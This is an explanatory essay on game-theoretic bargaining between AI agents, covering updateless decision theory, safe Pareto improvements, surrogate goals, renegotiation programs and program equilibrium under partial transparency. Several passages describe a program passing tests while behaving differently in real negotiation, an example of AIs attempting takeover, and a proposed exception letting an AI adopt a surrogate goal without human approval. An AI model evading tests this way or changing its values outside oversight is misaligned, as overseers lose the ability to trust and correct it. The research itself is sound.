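The standard illustration involves a fair coin and a perfectly reliable predictor. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000 only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

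In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin apply this to a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, knowing how she will respond. If she would swerve on seeing it drive straight, it drives straight and she gets −1. If she would drive straight regardless, it swerves to avoid a crash and she gets 0. An ordinary Alice would swerve because she prefers −1 to a crash, and the predictor takes advantage of this. An updateless Alice drives straight, as if she had committed to do so in advance.

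Whether this is wise depends on her prior, the probabilities she assigned before observing anything. Suppose some predictors are "crazy" and drive straight whatever she does, and that she loses 10 in a crash. If she always drives straight, she expects to lose 10 times the probability that the predictor is crazy. If she plans to swerve, she loses 1. She should plan to swerve if that probability is above 10%, even though a normal predictor will exploit this.

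The advantage also shrinks when both agents are updateless. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that each will avoid basing its demand on the other's, because that would weaken its position. They are then back in a game of Chicken where neither sees the other's move. Each has a reason to hold firm if it expects, based on its prior, that the other will probably give in, and their priors may not be compatible.

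Alice still faces the same underlying trade-off between conceding and making a rigid demand. Responding to what Bob does avoids fights but reduces her bargaining power. She can't escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what she learned about Bob, he can influence it, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless again.

The trade-off can arise even when Alice is only thinking. As she works out what Bob is likely to do, she may learn something about his commitment that she would rather not respond to. That risk gives her another reason to commit early.

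Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it responds to each fact only as its earlier self would have wanted. For example, Alice can learn that Bob has committed to demanding 100 and still refuse to give way.

This resolves the worry about learning, but Alice must still decide when to let what she learns affect her actions. Her decision depends on her prior, so two updateless agents with different priors can choose incompatible policies. They can still fight even if both know everything about each other's demands, because each decided in advance not to respond to what it learned.

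Another proposal is for agents to respond to facts they discover by calculation but stay updateless about what they observe. Thinking harder would then never put them at a disadvantage, and commitment races might become less of a problem. But agents may draw the line between calculation and observation in different places, and some may choose to ignore certain calculations to gain an advantage.

A third suggestion is to refuse a rigid opponent just often enough that being rigid leaves it worse off, much like accepting unfair demands only some of the time. But if Alice and Bob have different ideas of fairness, each may see the other's refusals as behaviour to discourage. Such rules could still prevent many conflicts among the kinds of agents that exist, even if none works for every possible prior.

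Bob must also believe that Alice is updateless and will remain so. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that ordinary reasoning works well for most decisions, so Alice may find it hard to abandon at the critical moment, and Bob may doubt that she will abandon it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on when agents keep their properties over time, including agents using different versions of updateless decision theory. Even if Alice's reasoning is stable, Bob needs a way to verify what it is.

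### When an agent hasn't thought of everything

A prior can also leave out a possibility. Macé and colleagues worry that commitment races might push early AIs to become updateless before they have thought of everything that matters. For example, Alice might always plan to drive straight because it has never occurred to her that a predictor could be crazy. She considers that possibility only when she sees one driving straight at her.

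If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and risks a crash she could have foreseen. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, given what she now knows is possible, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. For instance, if she decides she should have considered normal and crazy predictors equally likely, she swerves.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT stands for "updateless decision theory") tests such ideas with a variant of the coin toss in which the predictor returns a week later with the same request, based on the same toss. The agent's original prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so the calculation in favour of paying hasn't changed. An agent that never revises its prior could therefore keep paying every week.

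Open-minded updatelessness could prevent some disastrous commitments. If Kokotajlo's two AIs committed to different formulas for a fair deal because each had overlooked the other's formula, it would let them correct the mistake. But as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues, it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid responding to the other side's demands. An AI that knows both formulas may still insist on the one that favours it.

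An open-minded agent can also be exploited by an opponent that controls what it notices. In the game of Chicken, a normal predictor can drive straight so that Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, which gets her −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always both be optimal under the revised prior and prevent such exploitation. A policy that rules out exploitation would have Alice drive straight even when she thinks the predictor is probably crazy. They prefer the policy that is optimal under the revised prior and accept that opponents will sometimes exploit it.

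## Can agents limit the damage when their demands clash?

Even if nothing can guarantee that Alice and Bob make compatible demands, they can change what happens when their demands clash. They could commit in advance to something less destructive than a fight, without lowering their demands.

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 under the name "safe Pareto improvement". It is a change to how all parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. An agreement to replace every fight with something both Alice and Bob prefer qualifies, as long as they make the same demands they would have made without it. An agreement to split the units evenly doesn't, because it would leave Alice worse off if Bob would otherwise have accepted her demand for 60.

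### Simulated conflict and surrogate goals

One way agents can limit the damage is to simulate the conflict. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties about to go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

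Suppose a fight makes Alice and Bob lose 100 units each and gives each an even chance of winning the whole 100 at stake, so each expects −50. If they simulate the fight instead, the winner still takes the whole 100 and neither suffers the loss from fighting, so each expects 50. But once Bob knows a failed negotiation is worth 50 to him, he has no reason to accept 40. The agents therefore have to commit to bargaining as though failure still meant −50.

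An agent can also change what its successor cares about. Suppose Bob threatens to wreck Alice's data centre unless she gives up some of her units. If he carried out the threat, she would lose 50 and he would lose 20. Alice could build a successor that dislikes the smashing of a worthless crystal about as much as the loss of the data centre. This new concern is a surrogate goal, meant to draw threats away from what Alice actually values. If Bob threatens the crystal instead and smashes it when the successor refuses, the data centre survives.

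The successor must be as likely to give in to a threat against the crystal as to an equally credible threat against the data centre. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this concession equivalence. If the successor gave in to crystal threats less often, Bob would go back to threatening the data centre, and if it gave in more often, Alice would be easier to exploit. Bob also needs a small reason to switch targets, so he should lose slightly less by smashing the crystal than by wrecking the data centre, perhaps 19 instead of 20. The difference may have to be larger if he doubts that the successor treats the two threats alike. Alice can get this benefit without broadly changing her successor's goals, as long as it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

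### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

Oesterheld and Conitzer studied people who delegate a game to representatives and can't say how likely each outcome is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why such people might still agree to change the game. In Chicken, if each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will agree to toss a coin over who dares, even though the coin would rule out a crash. Players may also misreport their expectations to get better terms. A safe Pareto improvement avoids the dispute by replacing the game with one that has the same strategic structure but higher payoffs.

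In one of their examples, two players, Alice and Bob, can each dare or swerve. Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0. He always does better by swerving, so he would never normally concede, but the players can use this option. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve" without seeing the other's choice, and they commit to a plan for every pair of choices. For example, if Alice writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", she dares, he concedes and she pays him 3, which leaves her with 5 and him with 3. The table shows the payoffs in the original game and, after each arrow, the payoffs under the plan, with Alice's first.

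| | Bob chooses "dare" | Bob chooses "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses "dare"** | (−9, −9) → (−2, −2) | (5, 1) → (5, 3) |
| **Alice chooses "swerve"** | (1, 5) → (3, 5) | (3, 3) → (4, 4) |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles the player prefers, so neither player has a reason to choose differently. Both should expect the outcome under the plan to match the one they expected in the original game, and no outcome is worse for either of them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the assumption behind this, which is that people play two games in matching ways if the games have the same structure and neither contains an action that is always worse than another. An outsider can use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers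 a friend who must decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow, without knowing how they would play either.

This method can't help Alice and Bob if they choose between hard and soft policies for dividing the 100 units. They already divide all 100 units in three of the four outcomes, so no plan can give one agent more there without giving the other less. Alice's payoffs of 100, 50 and 0 must therefore stay the same, and any rescaling that doesn't change them also doesn't change her payoff of −50 in the fourth outcome.

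Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a way around this if the agents can make payments and find an outside bettor. The agents commit never to fight. When both choose the hard policy, they pay the bettor the 200 units a fight would have destroyed, so each still ends at −50. The bettor buys the right to this payment in advance. If both agents choose the hard policy a quarter of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 50 units. Selling it at that price and splitting the money raises each agent's expected payoff from 25 to 50.

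The sale doesn't affect the agents' incentives, because each receives the same 25 units whichever policy it chooses. But neither agent may commit to a policy before the sale, because the agents could then raise the price by making a clash more likely. The bettor must have no influence over the agents' choices, and the agents shouldn't learn the price until they have chosen, since they might infer something about each other from it.

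A simpler option would be to make a clash less harmful and leave everything else the same. This needs no payments or bettors, but it changes the strategic situation, so whether Alice would want to do it depends on how she expects Bob to respond.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues study this question with renegotiation programs. Such a program consists of a default program, which can be almost any program for making demands, and a rule for proposing improvements. When Alice's renegotiation program meets Bob's program, it takes these steps:

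1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, Alice's default program handles the negotiation as usual.
2. If it is, Alice's program works out what would happen if the two default programs faced each other. This is the default outcome.
3. It compares what each side proposes in place of the default outcome. A proposal may not leave either agent worse off than the default outcome would.
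4. If the proposals match, it carries out Alice's part of the improvement. Otherwise, it makes the demand that her default program would have made.

Suppose both default programs demand 60, and both sides propose walking away with nothing after a clash. Each then gets 0 instead of −50. If Bob's default program demands only 40, the default outcome is a 60–40 division. No other outcome is better for both, so the programs keep it.

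Renegotiating this way differs from lowering a demand. If Alice's program backed down to 40 whenever Bob demanded 60, he could gain 20 units by raising his demand from 40 to 60. Against her renegotiation program, the same move would reduce his share from 40 units to none. She also still demands 60 from Bob if he won't renegotiate.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both AIs keep their demands, but each proposes that if they can't agree, they should both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They still end up in conflict, but it is less destructive.

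Both agents benefit if both renegotiate, but each still has to want to use a program that does so. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that Alice does no worse by using one if she is certain that Bob won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. Not punishing her means that when the two programs don't renegotiate, Bob's program responds to hers exactly as it would to her default program. If Bob's program never renegotiates, or if the proposals don't match, she gets what she would have got with her default program. If the proposals match, she gets at least as much. Since this shows only that she does no worse, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent chooses to renegotiate when it would otherwise be indifferent.

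### Why one proposal isn't enough

The proposals have to match exactly, so the original problem returns. If Alice proposes to settle a clash at 60–40 and Bob proposes 40–60, they fight. One party to a territorial dispute might accept only a lottery that reflects its military strength, while the other accepts only a fair coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

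Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied the problem in randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Safe Pareto improvements were more common and more valuable when the players could make payments. But payments also tended to make it harder to settle on one improvement, because players can use them to shift gains from one side to the other.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce the problem by letting each program name a set of outcomes that it would accept after a clash. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there would help one agent without hurting another. For example, if Alice and Bob choose their sets by Yudkowsky's fairness rule and each thinks it deserves 60, they settle on 40 each. Here they use the fairness rule only after their demands have clashed.

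The agents have to use the same selection rule, but choosing it needn't become another dispute over who gets what. If the rule favours Alice, Bob can compensate by leaving her favourite outcomes out of his set. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing a rule to choosing a programming language, where agents need to make the same choice but have no reason to prefer one option.

If an agent's set is fixed, adding a division to it can lower her payoff. Suppose Alice accepts only 60–40 after a clash and is considering whether to accept 50–50 too. If Bob accepts only 50–50, adding it raises her payoff from −50 to 50. But if Bob accepts both divisions, the selection rule might pick 50–50, giving her 50 instead of 60. She can avoid this loss by making her set depend on Bob's program, so that she accepts 50–50 only when they would otherwise fight.

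Bob then has a reason to be stubborn. If he accepts 60–40, he gets 40, but if he refuses everything except 50–50, Alice's program gives in and he gets 50. She needs to offer a fallback that prevents the fight without rewarding him for holding out.

### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues find such a fallback by using each agent's payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. This pair of payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum, a concept they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. In the running example, it is (0, 0), because Alice's least preferred efficient division gives her 0 and Bob's gives him 0. With a payoff of 0, each agent is as well off as if it had conceded everything, and 50 units better off than after a fight. In the Scheduling Game, the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each person, which is what they get from slot 3.

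Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs would otherwise fight. Alice adds to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 0 and her 0 or more. Bob adds to his set every outcome that gives Alice exactly 0 and him 0 or more. The only outcome they both add is (0, 0), which is now in both sets, so they no longer need to fight.

More generally, Alice's extension depends on what the two programs would have reached without it. If Bob would have got less than his Pareto meet minimum payoff, she adds outcomes that bring him up to it. Otherwise, she adds only outcomes that leave his payoff unchanged. None of the additions makes her worse off. Her program has to examine Bob's program to determine which outcomes to add, so her set has to be conditional.

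The main theorem concerns subjective equilibria, in which each program is best given its owner's beliefs. If some agent gets less than its Pareto meet minimum payoff in such an equilibrium, every agent can extend its set as described. The new programs are then also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every agent gets at least its Pareto meet minimum payoff.

The theorem applies to any number of agents. It assumes that they know each other's payoffs, commit independently of each other and can verify each other's programs. It also needs three more specific assumptions:

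- Each agent is certain that a program which never renegotiates will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- Each agent is certain that if it extends its set, the other programs will change their own sets only by adding outcomes from the same extension.
- The selection rule is consistent. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule would have picked, then the new pick is at least as good for everyone too.

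The proof covers each program that Alice thinks Bob might submit. If his set contains none of the outcomes she adds, the overlap and the result stay the same. If his set contains some of them, the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both agents as the old result. Because the selection rule is consistent, the new result is also at least as good for both. Alice therefore never loses by extending her set, whatever probabilities she assigns to Bob's possible programs.

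The same argument applies to Bob. If both would otherwise have fought and both extend their sets, the overlap contains (0, 0), and the rule picks an outcome at least as good as that for each of them. As with the decision to renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an agent extends its set when doing so doesn't change its expected payoff.

Rabin had already shown that players who communicate before a game and know each other's strategies get at least these payoffs in equilibrium. The new theorem gives a similar guarantee even when Alice and Bob are wrong about each other. The fairness rule gives the same guarantee when everyone uses it, but Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that Yudkowsky did not prove that each agent would choose to follow it.

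### Why the guarantee stops there

At (0, 0), Alice and Bob avoid a fight but leave all 100 units unclaimed. They could do better if both were willing to accept 50–50 after a clash, but each may hope for more. If Alice is almost certain that Bob would rather let her have everything than fight, she has little reason to accept a fallback that gives him anything. If he believes the same about her, their sets overlap only at (0, 0).

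DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that beliefs like these are always possible in games where the players' interests partly conflict, even if the players can renegotiate repeatedly. The same assumptions therefore can't guarantee more than this bound, though agents with more generous sets can do better.

The guarantee is worth more the worse the conflict would have been. It saves each agent 50 units in the running example, and would save each 200 if a fight left both at −200. In a nuclear standoff where both sides would rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, it would rule out annihilation. It would not help agents who each do as well in a conflict as they would by conceding everything.

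### Could Bob gain by narrowing his set?

The theorem requires Alice to be certain that Bob won't become less generous because she extends her set. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Bob might have a reason to do so. Alice's extension gives him a fallback however few outcomes he will accept, so he has less to lose by holding out for a better deal.

In a simplified example, suppose Alice is sure to accept 60–40 after a clash and might also accept 40–60, and the selection rule picks 60–40 if both agents accept it. Bob's program can check whether she offers (0, 0) as a fallback, but apart from that check, he must decide in advance what to accept. He can accept 60–40 and get 40 units, or hold out for 40–60.

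If Alice offers no fallback, holding out leads to a fight unless she accepts 40–60, so Bob should hold out only if he thinks the chance of her accepting is above about 82%. If she always offers the fallback, the worst he can get is 0, and the threshold falls to about 67%. A Bob who puts the chance at 75% would therefore narrow his set and hold out because of her offer. If she then does not accept 40–60, she gets 0 instead of 60.

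This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes Alice's certainty, but it makes that certainty harder to justify. The proposed repair is for Alice to extend her set only if Bob's set is at least as generous as it would have been without the extension. If he narrowed it, he would lose the fallback and risk a fight again. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes this change as apparently straightforward but still needing formal confirmation.

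In 2024, Macé and colleagues wrote that their result "places few requirements" on agents' beliefs and called its assumptions mild, but in July 2026 they revised the essay to describe the assumptions as arguably strong. They also hoped to write up a corrected version of the paper, and the Center's agenda lists reworking the algorithm as a research goal.

The agenda also describes a concern about agents that never renegotiate, which it credits to Finnveden and James Faville. If such an agent examines Alice's renegotiation program and her default program closely, it has no reason to treat them differently, because it will only ever face the default. But agents may prefer to use cruder information, since responding to every detail of an opponent's program can leave them open to exploitation. If Bob never renegotiates and demands more from anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, Alice's willingness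 to renegotiate could leave her worse off.

### Does a safety net raise demands?

A renegotiation program keeps the demands of its default program, but Alice chooses that default knowing the fallback exists. If a refusal means a fight, she should give up a sure 50 to demand all 100 only if Bob yields with probability above 2/3. If a refusal instead leaves both agents with 0, the threshold falls to 1/2.

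Now suppose that Alice and Bob each think there is a 60% chance that the other would yield to a demand for everything. Without the fallback, both ask for 50 and get it. With the fallback, both demand 100 and get nothing, so each is 50 units worse off.

This is possible because a safe Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off only if the original strategies stay the same. Here, the agents start from more aggressive strategies because they expect the improvement to protect them. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Oesterheld has described a related gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. Even if Alice does better with the improved version of a strategy than with the original, it doesn't follow that she should use either, because a third strategy may be better still.

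Bob can anticipate that Alice will demand more, and he may refuse to take part unless he knows that his participation won't encourage her. The Center considers two conditions he might impose:

- **Participation independence.** Alice makes the same demands as she would have made if Bob had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** Alice makes the same demands as she would have made if she had known, before choosing them, that Bob would not take part.

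In the example, Alice's program demands 100 whether or not Bob's program renegotiates, so it satisfies participation independence. But if Alice had known beforehand that Bob's program wouldn't renegotiate, she would have demanded only 50, so her program violates foreknowledge independence.

The argument for participation independence is that Bob faces the same demand whether or not he renegotiates, so agreeing to renegotiate can't weaken his position. The programs in the theorem satisfy this condition because the agents choose them independently and each makes the same demand whether or not the other side renegotiates. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the inflated demands in the example.

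Foreknowledge independence would rule them out, but the Center finds the argument for requiring it less clear. One advantage is that it limits the harm when the other side doesn't renegotiate. If Bob asks for 50 and doesn't renegotiate, and Alice asks for 100 because she knows about safe Pareto improvements, they fight. Under foreknowledge independence, she would ask for 50, as she would have if she had never heard of safe Pareto improvements, and they would avoid the fight.

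The condition may be hard to satisfy, because many earlier decisions can affect what an agent later demands. Oesterheld imagines someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years and expects to use surrogate goals. That expectation might lead the person to make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI systems. These decisions could make the person's bargaining position more aggressive, even if nobody changes the AI's demands after adding the surrogate goal.

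It may therefore matter whether Alice gives her successor a surrogate goal before or after the demands are chosen. If she gives it the goal first and lets it choose the demands, the successor cares about the threats they might provoke and has no reason to inflate them. If Alice fixes the demands first, she knows that any threats will target something she doesn't value, so she may demand more.

### How early commitments could rule out an agreement

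The Center expects advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. It worries that AIs or their developers might close off the option first, either by making it impossible or by removing the other side's reason to take part. If Alice has irrevocably committed to fight anyone who refuses her demand for 60, she can't add a renegotiation step later. Even if she left room for one, Bob might refuse to take part because he suspects she chose 60 with renegotiation in mind.

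An AI that waits for its rival to commit could also miss its chance to renegotiate. The theorem assumes that agents commit independently of each other, and they might have less reason to renegotiate if one moves first. The Center reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to need the independence assumption, but it hasn't checked this precisely.

A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give that approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult humans. It thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, although the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied.

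The Center wants to collect such scenarios and turn them into a checklist that AIs and developers could consult before making commitments. A checklist would be less useful if the main danger is a commitment race, because agents in a hurry may not consult it. Advice to delay commitments could also backfire, because a renegotiation program is itself a commitment. Such a program prevents a fight only if both agents have adopted one before their demands clash.

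## What if the other program can be only partly verified?

Alice demands everything only after proving that Bob's program would accept, and a renegotiation program first checks what kind of program the other side has. These checks may not be feasible if Bob's program is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues note that proving things about the output of such a program may be difficult or impossible. Alice could still run the program and see what it does, or estimate what kind of program it is.

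### Running the other program

Suppose Alice's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma runs Bob's program against hers and copies its action. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that this works if Bob chooses his program after seeing hers, because her program will cooperate if his does. But if Bob submits the same program as Alice, neither ever finishes, because each run starts another and waits for its result. Löb's theorem lets proof-based programs avoid a similar regress, but it doesn't help a program that only runs its opponent.

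Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (online 2018, print 2019) introduced the program described earlier, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the action of the program it runs. The chain of runs ends when a program cooperates outright. If ε is 5%, about one chain in a hundred takes more than 90 runs.

Bob gains nothing by defecting against this program. Take the earlier payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. If Bob's program cooperates with probability *q*, Alice's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and Bob expects

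1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

When ε is below 1/2, Bob's expected payoff increases with *q*, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. With ε at 5%, always defecting would earn him only 1.1. Bob's program also can't be written to cooperate in Alice's simulation and defect in the real encounter, because it receives the same input in both.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round. Other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can be converted into programs in the same way, and each program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy it came from.

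A small ε leads to long chains, which Filan called wasteful because the programs go back and forth many times without gaining any new information. Oesterheld suggested that a program could detect the pattern, draw the chain's length at random and skip the intermediate runs.

Alice and Bob don't need to agree on whether to use simulation or proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither owner gains by switching. The argument is simplest if Alice's program looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, Bob's program will cooperate". This proof is easy to find because Bob's program either cooperates outright or copies hers. Both programs therefore cooperate.

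Like FairBot, the simulating program cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could have exploited. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake. Bob might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If Alice's program exploits CooperateBot, it loses the other program's cooperation.

Simulation suits Alice's bargaining program less well. She wants to know whether Bob would accept nothing *if* she demanded 100, so the chain of simulations has to start with that demand. Suppose her program demands 100 outright with probability 5%. Otherwise it runs Bob's program, demands 100 if that run accepts nothing, and demands 50 if it doesn't. If Bob concedes, she still gets everything. But if Bob always demands 50, they now fight 5% of the time, which lowers her expected payoff from 50 to 45. Two copies of her program fight almost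 10% of the time and get about 40 each on average. An unsuccessful proof search uses up computation but doesn't cause these fights.

### Which outcomes can simulation sustain?

Oesterheld's program runs its opponent only once, and a single run may not catch a program that cheats occasionally. This matters in an example from Cooper and colleagues, where Alice has $3 that she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Both do better if she sends the money and he returns $4 than if she keeps it.

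Suppose Alice runs Bob's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. If Bob's program is greedy a quarter of the time, it passes her check three times in four, and he averages $2.25 instead of the $2 he would get by always being fair. If she runs his program twice and requires both runs to be fair, being greedy some of the time never raises his average. Bob's program can be fair without simulating hers, so her two runs always finish.

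When a program runs several simulations of others that are simulating too, the number of runs can grow without limit. To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues have each program first draw a random "time step", which sets how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game it can look back on. The program then runs the others with altered random inputs that place them at earlier steps. A program at the first step acts without simulating anyone, so the process ends. Many of the runs are duplicates. The expected running time is finite if the programs store and reuse the results, but infinite for small ε if they don't.

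Without shared randomness, this method falls short of Tennenholtz's theorem because the players sometimes can't coordinate a punishment. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If one pirate alone tries to take more, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a theft.

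Suppose the first pirate's program steals three quarters of the time. The other two each detect this in their simulations and hire a lawyer at most three quarters of the time. Without shared randomness they do so independently, so both hire one only 9/16 of the time. The thief averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 it would get from cooperating. The other two could respond by stealing as well, but the thief would still average more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program relying only on simulation can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

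### Acting on a belief

Alice may be unable to run Bob's program. She might know only which company built it, or have only a language model's opinion of its code. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its text. A belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A "transparency map" determines which belief results from each actual program. If the map always identifies the program with certainty, the game is an ordinary program game. If it produces the same belief for every program, a player's choice of program reveals nothing, and the players are in effect choosing actions directly.

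A program that used to require proof now needs a rule for acting on probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues' version of DupocBot takes each program the opponent might be and searches for a proof that that program would cooperate. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called the caution parameter. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the opponent being DupocBot, 35% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It finds proofs for the first two, which total 85%, so it cooperates if the caution parameter is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

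This rule gives up DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation. If the opponent in the example is actually DefectBot, the program cooperates while DefectBot defects. The proofs also don't quite match the real situation, because they show what each candidate would do if it knew for certain whom it was facing, while the actual opponent, like the program, has only a belief about that.

Alice can use her payoffs to decide how cautious her program should be. If Bob would otherwise settle for half, demanding everything is better for her only when the chance that he accepts is above 2/3, as before. Her program should therefore demand everything only if it assigns a total probability of more than 2/3 to provably compliant programs. If a fight left her at −200 instead of −50, the threshold would be 5/6.

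### When the programs can change undetected

A belief about the other program can help enforce a deal only if it changes when that program's behaviour changes. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, the player could substitute another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game (those in which nobody randomises over programs) lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

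Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but Bob's action isn't a best reply to Alice's. Bob could substitute a look-alike that takes a better action. Alice's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so Bob would gain, which contradicts equilibrium. The same argument applies to Alice, so their actions must be best replies to each other. Conversely, programs that always take the actions of a Nash equilibrium are themselves in equilibrium.

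In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The theorem rules out less when Alice and Bob divide 100 units, because every division that uses all 100 is already an equilibrium of the original game. It does rule out agreements that depend on restraint, such as taking 40 each under Yudkowsky's fairness rule, because Bob could submit a look-alike that demands 60. A look-alike could also exploit an agreement to walk away with nothing after a clash, by agreeing to it and then claiming everything.

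Even uncertain detection can prevent this. In *Translucent Players* (2016), people in social dilemmas believe that, with some probability, others will detect a planned defection and defect in response. With the payoffs used above, a defector gets 3 if undetected and 1 if detected, so cooperating is better if the chance of detection is above one half. A lower chance is enough to protect the 40–40 agreement. If Bob's demand for 60 leads to a fight whenever Alice detects it, he gains from it only if the chance of detection is below about 18%. A weak test can therefore deter cheating when a fight would be very damaging, as long as Alice is committed to fight.

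The same reasoning applies to a test of whether Bob's program would concede. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that it is compliant, meaning it would accept getting nothing, and that otherwise it would insist on half. If every compliant program passes her test, a pass makes demanding 100 worthwhile only if fewer than half of the non-compliant programs pass. If all the non-compliant programs pass, a pass leaves her estimate at 50%.

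Bob can also influence how his program looks to Alice. Just as a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits from looking like a cooperator, Bob benefits if a program that would concede looks like one that would fight, because Alice then asks for less. But if she can't tell the two apart at all, she has no reason to believe that any program would fight, just as Schelling's bargainers have no reason to believe each other's announcements. Bob's floor of 50 therefore protects him only if Alice can distinguish his program from one without that floor.

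This is why surface features make poor tests. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winner included such words in its code and defected anyway.

Tests of behaviour can fail too. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if Alice sees only how Bob's program responds to a set of test inputs, he can change its behaviour on every other input without her noticing. Such tests deter him only if his program can't distinguish them from the real negotiation. Oesterheld's simulations meet this condition by design, but a test that Alice runs months before the negotiation may not.

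### Experiments on transparency and cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency cooperation needs, using eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate the opponent. One of those four copies whatever the opponent would do to CooperateBot. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

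They computed every equilibrium of the resulting game. They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Players always cooperate in the first group and never cooperate in the second, and the third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate about 61% of the time. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and the program that copies how the opponent treats CooperateBot.

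The researchers then made each program's signal about its opponent less precise. In one set of runs, the program's belief favoured programs that behave like the actual opponent, with similarity measured by how many programs in the library the two treat differently. In the other set, it favoured programs with similar code. Transparency is the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. The researchers varied it in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium, for the six levels of caution they report in detail.

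| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
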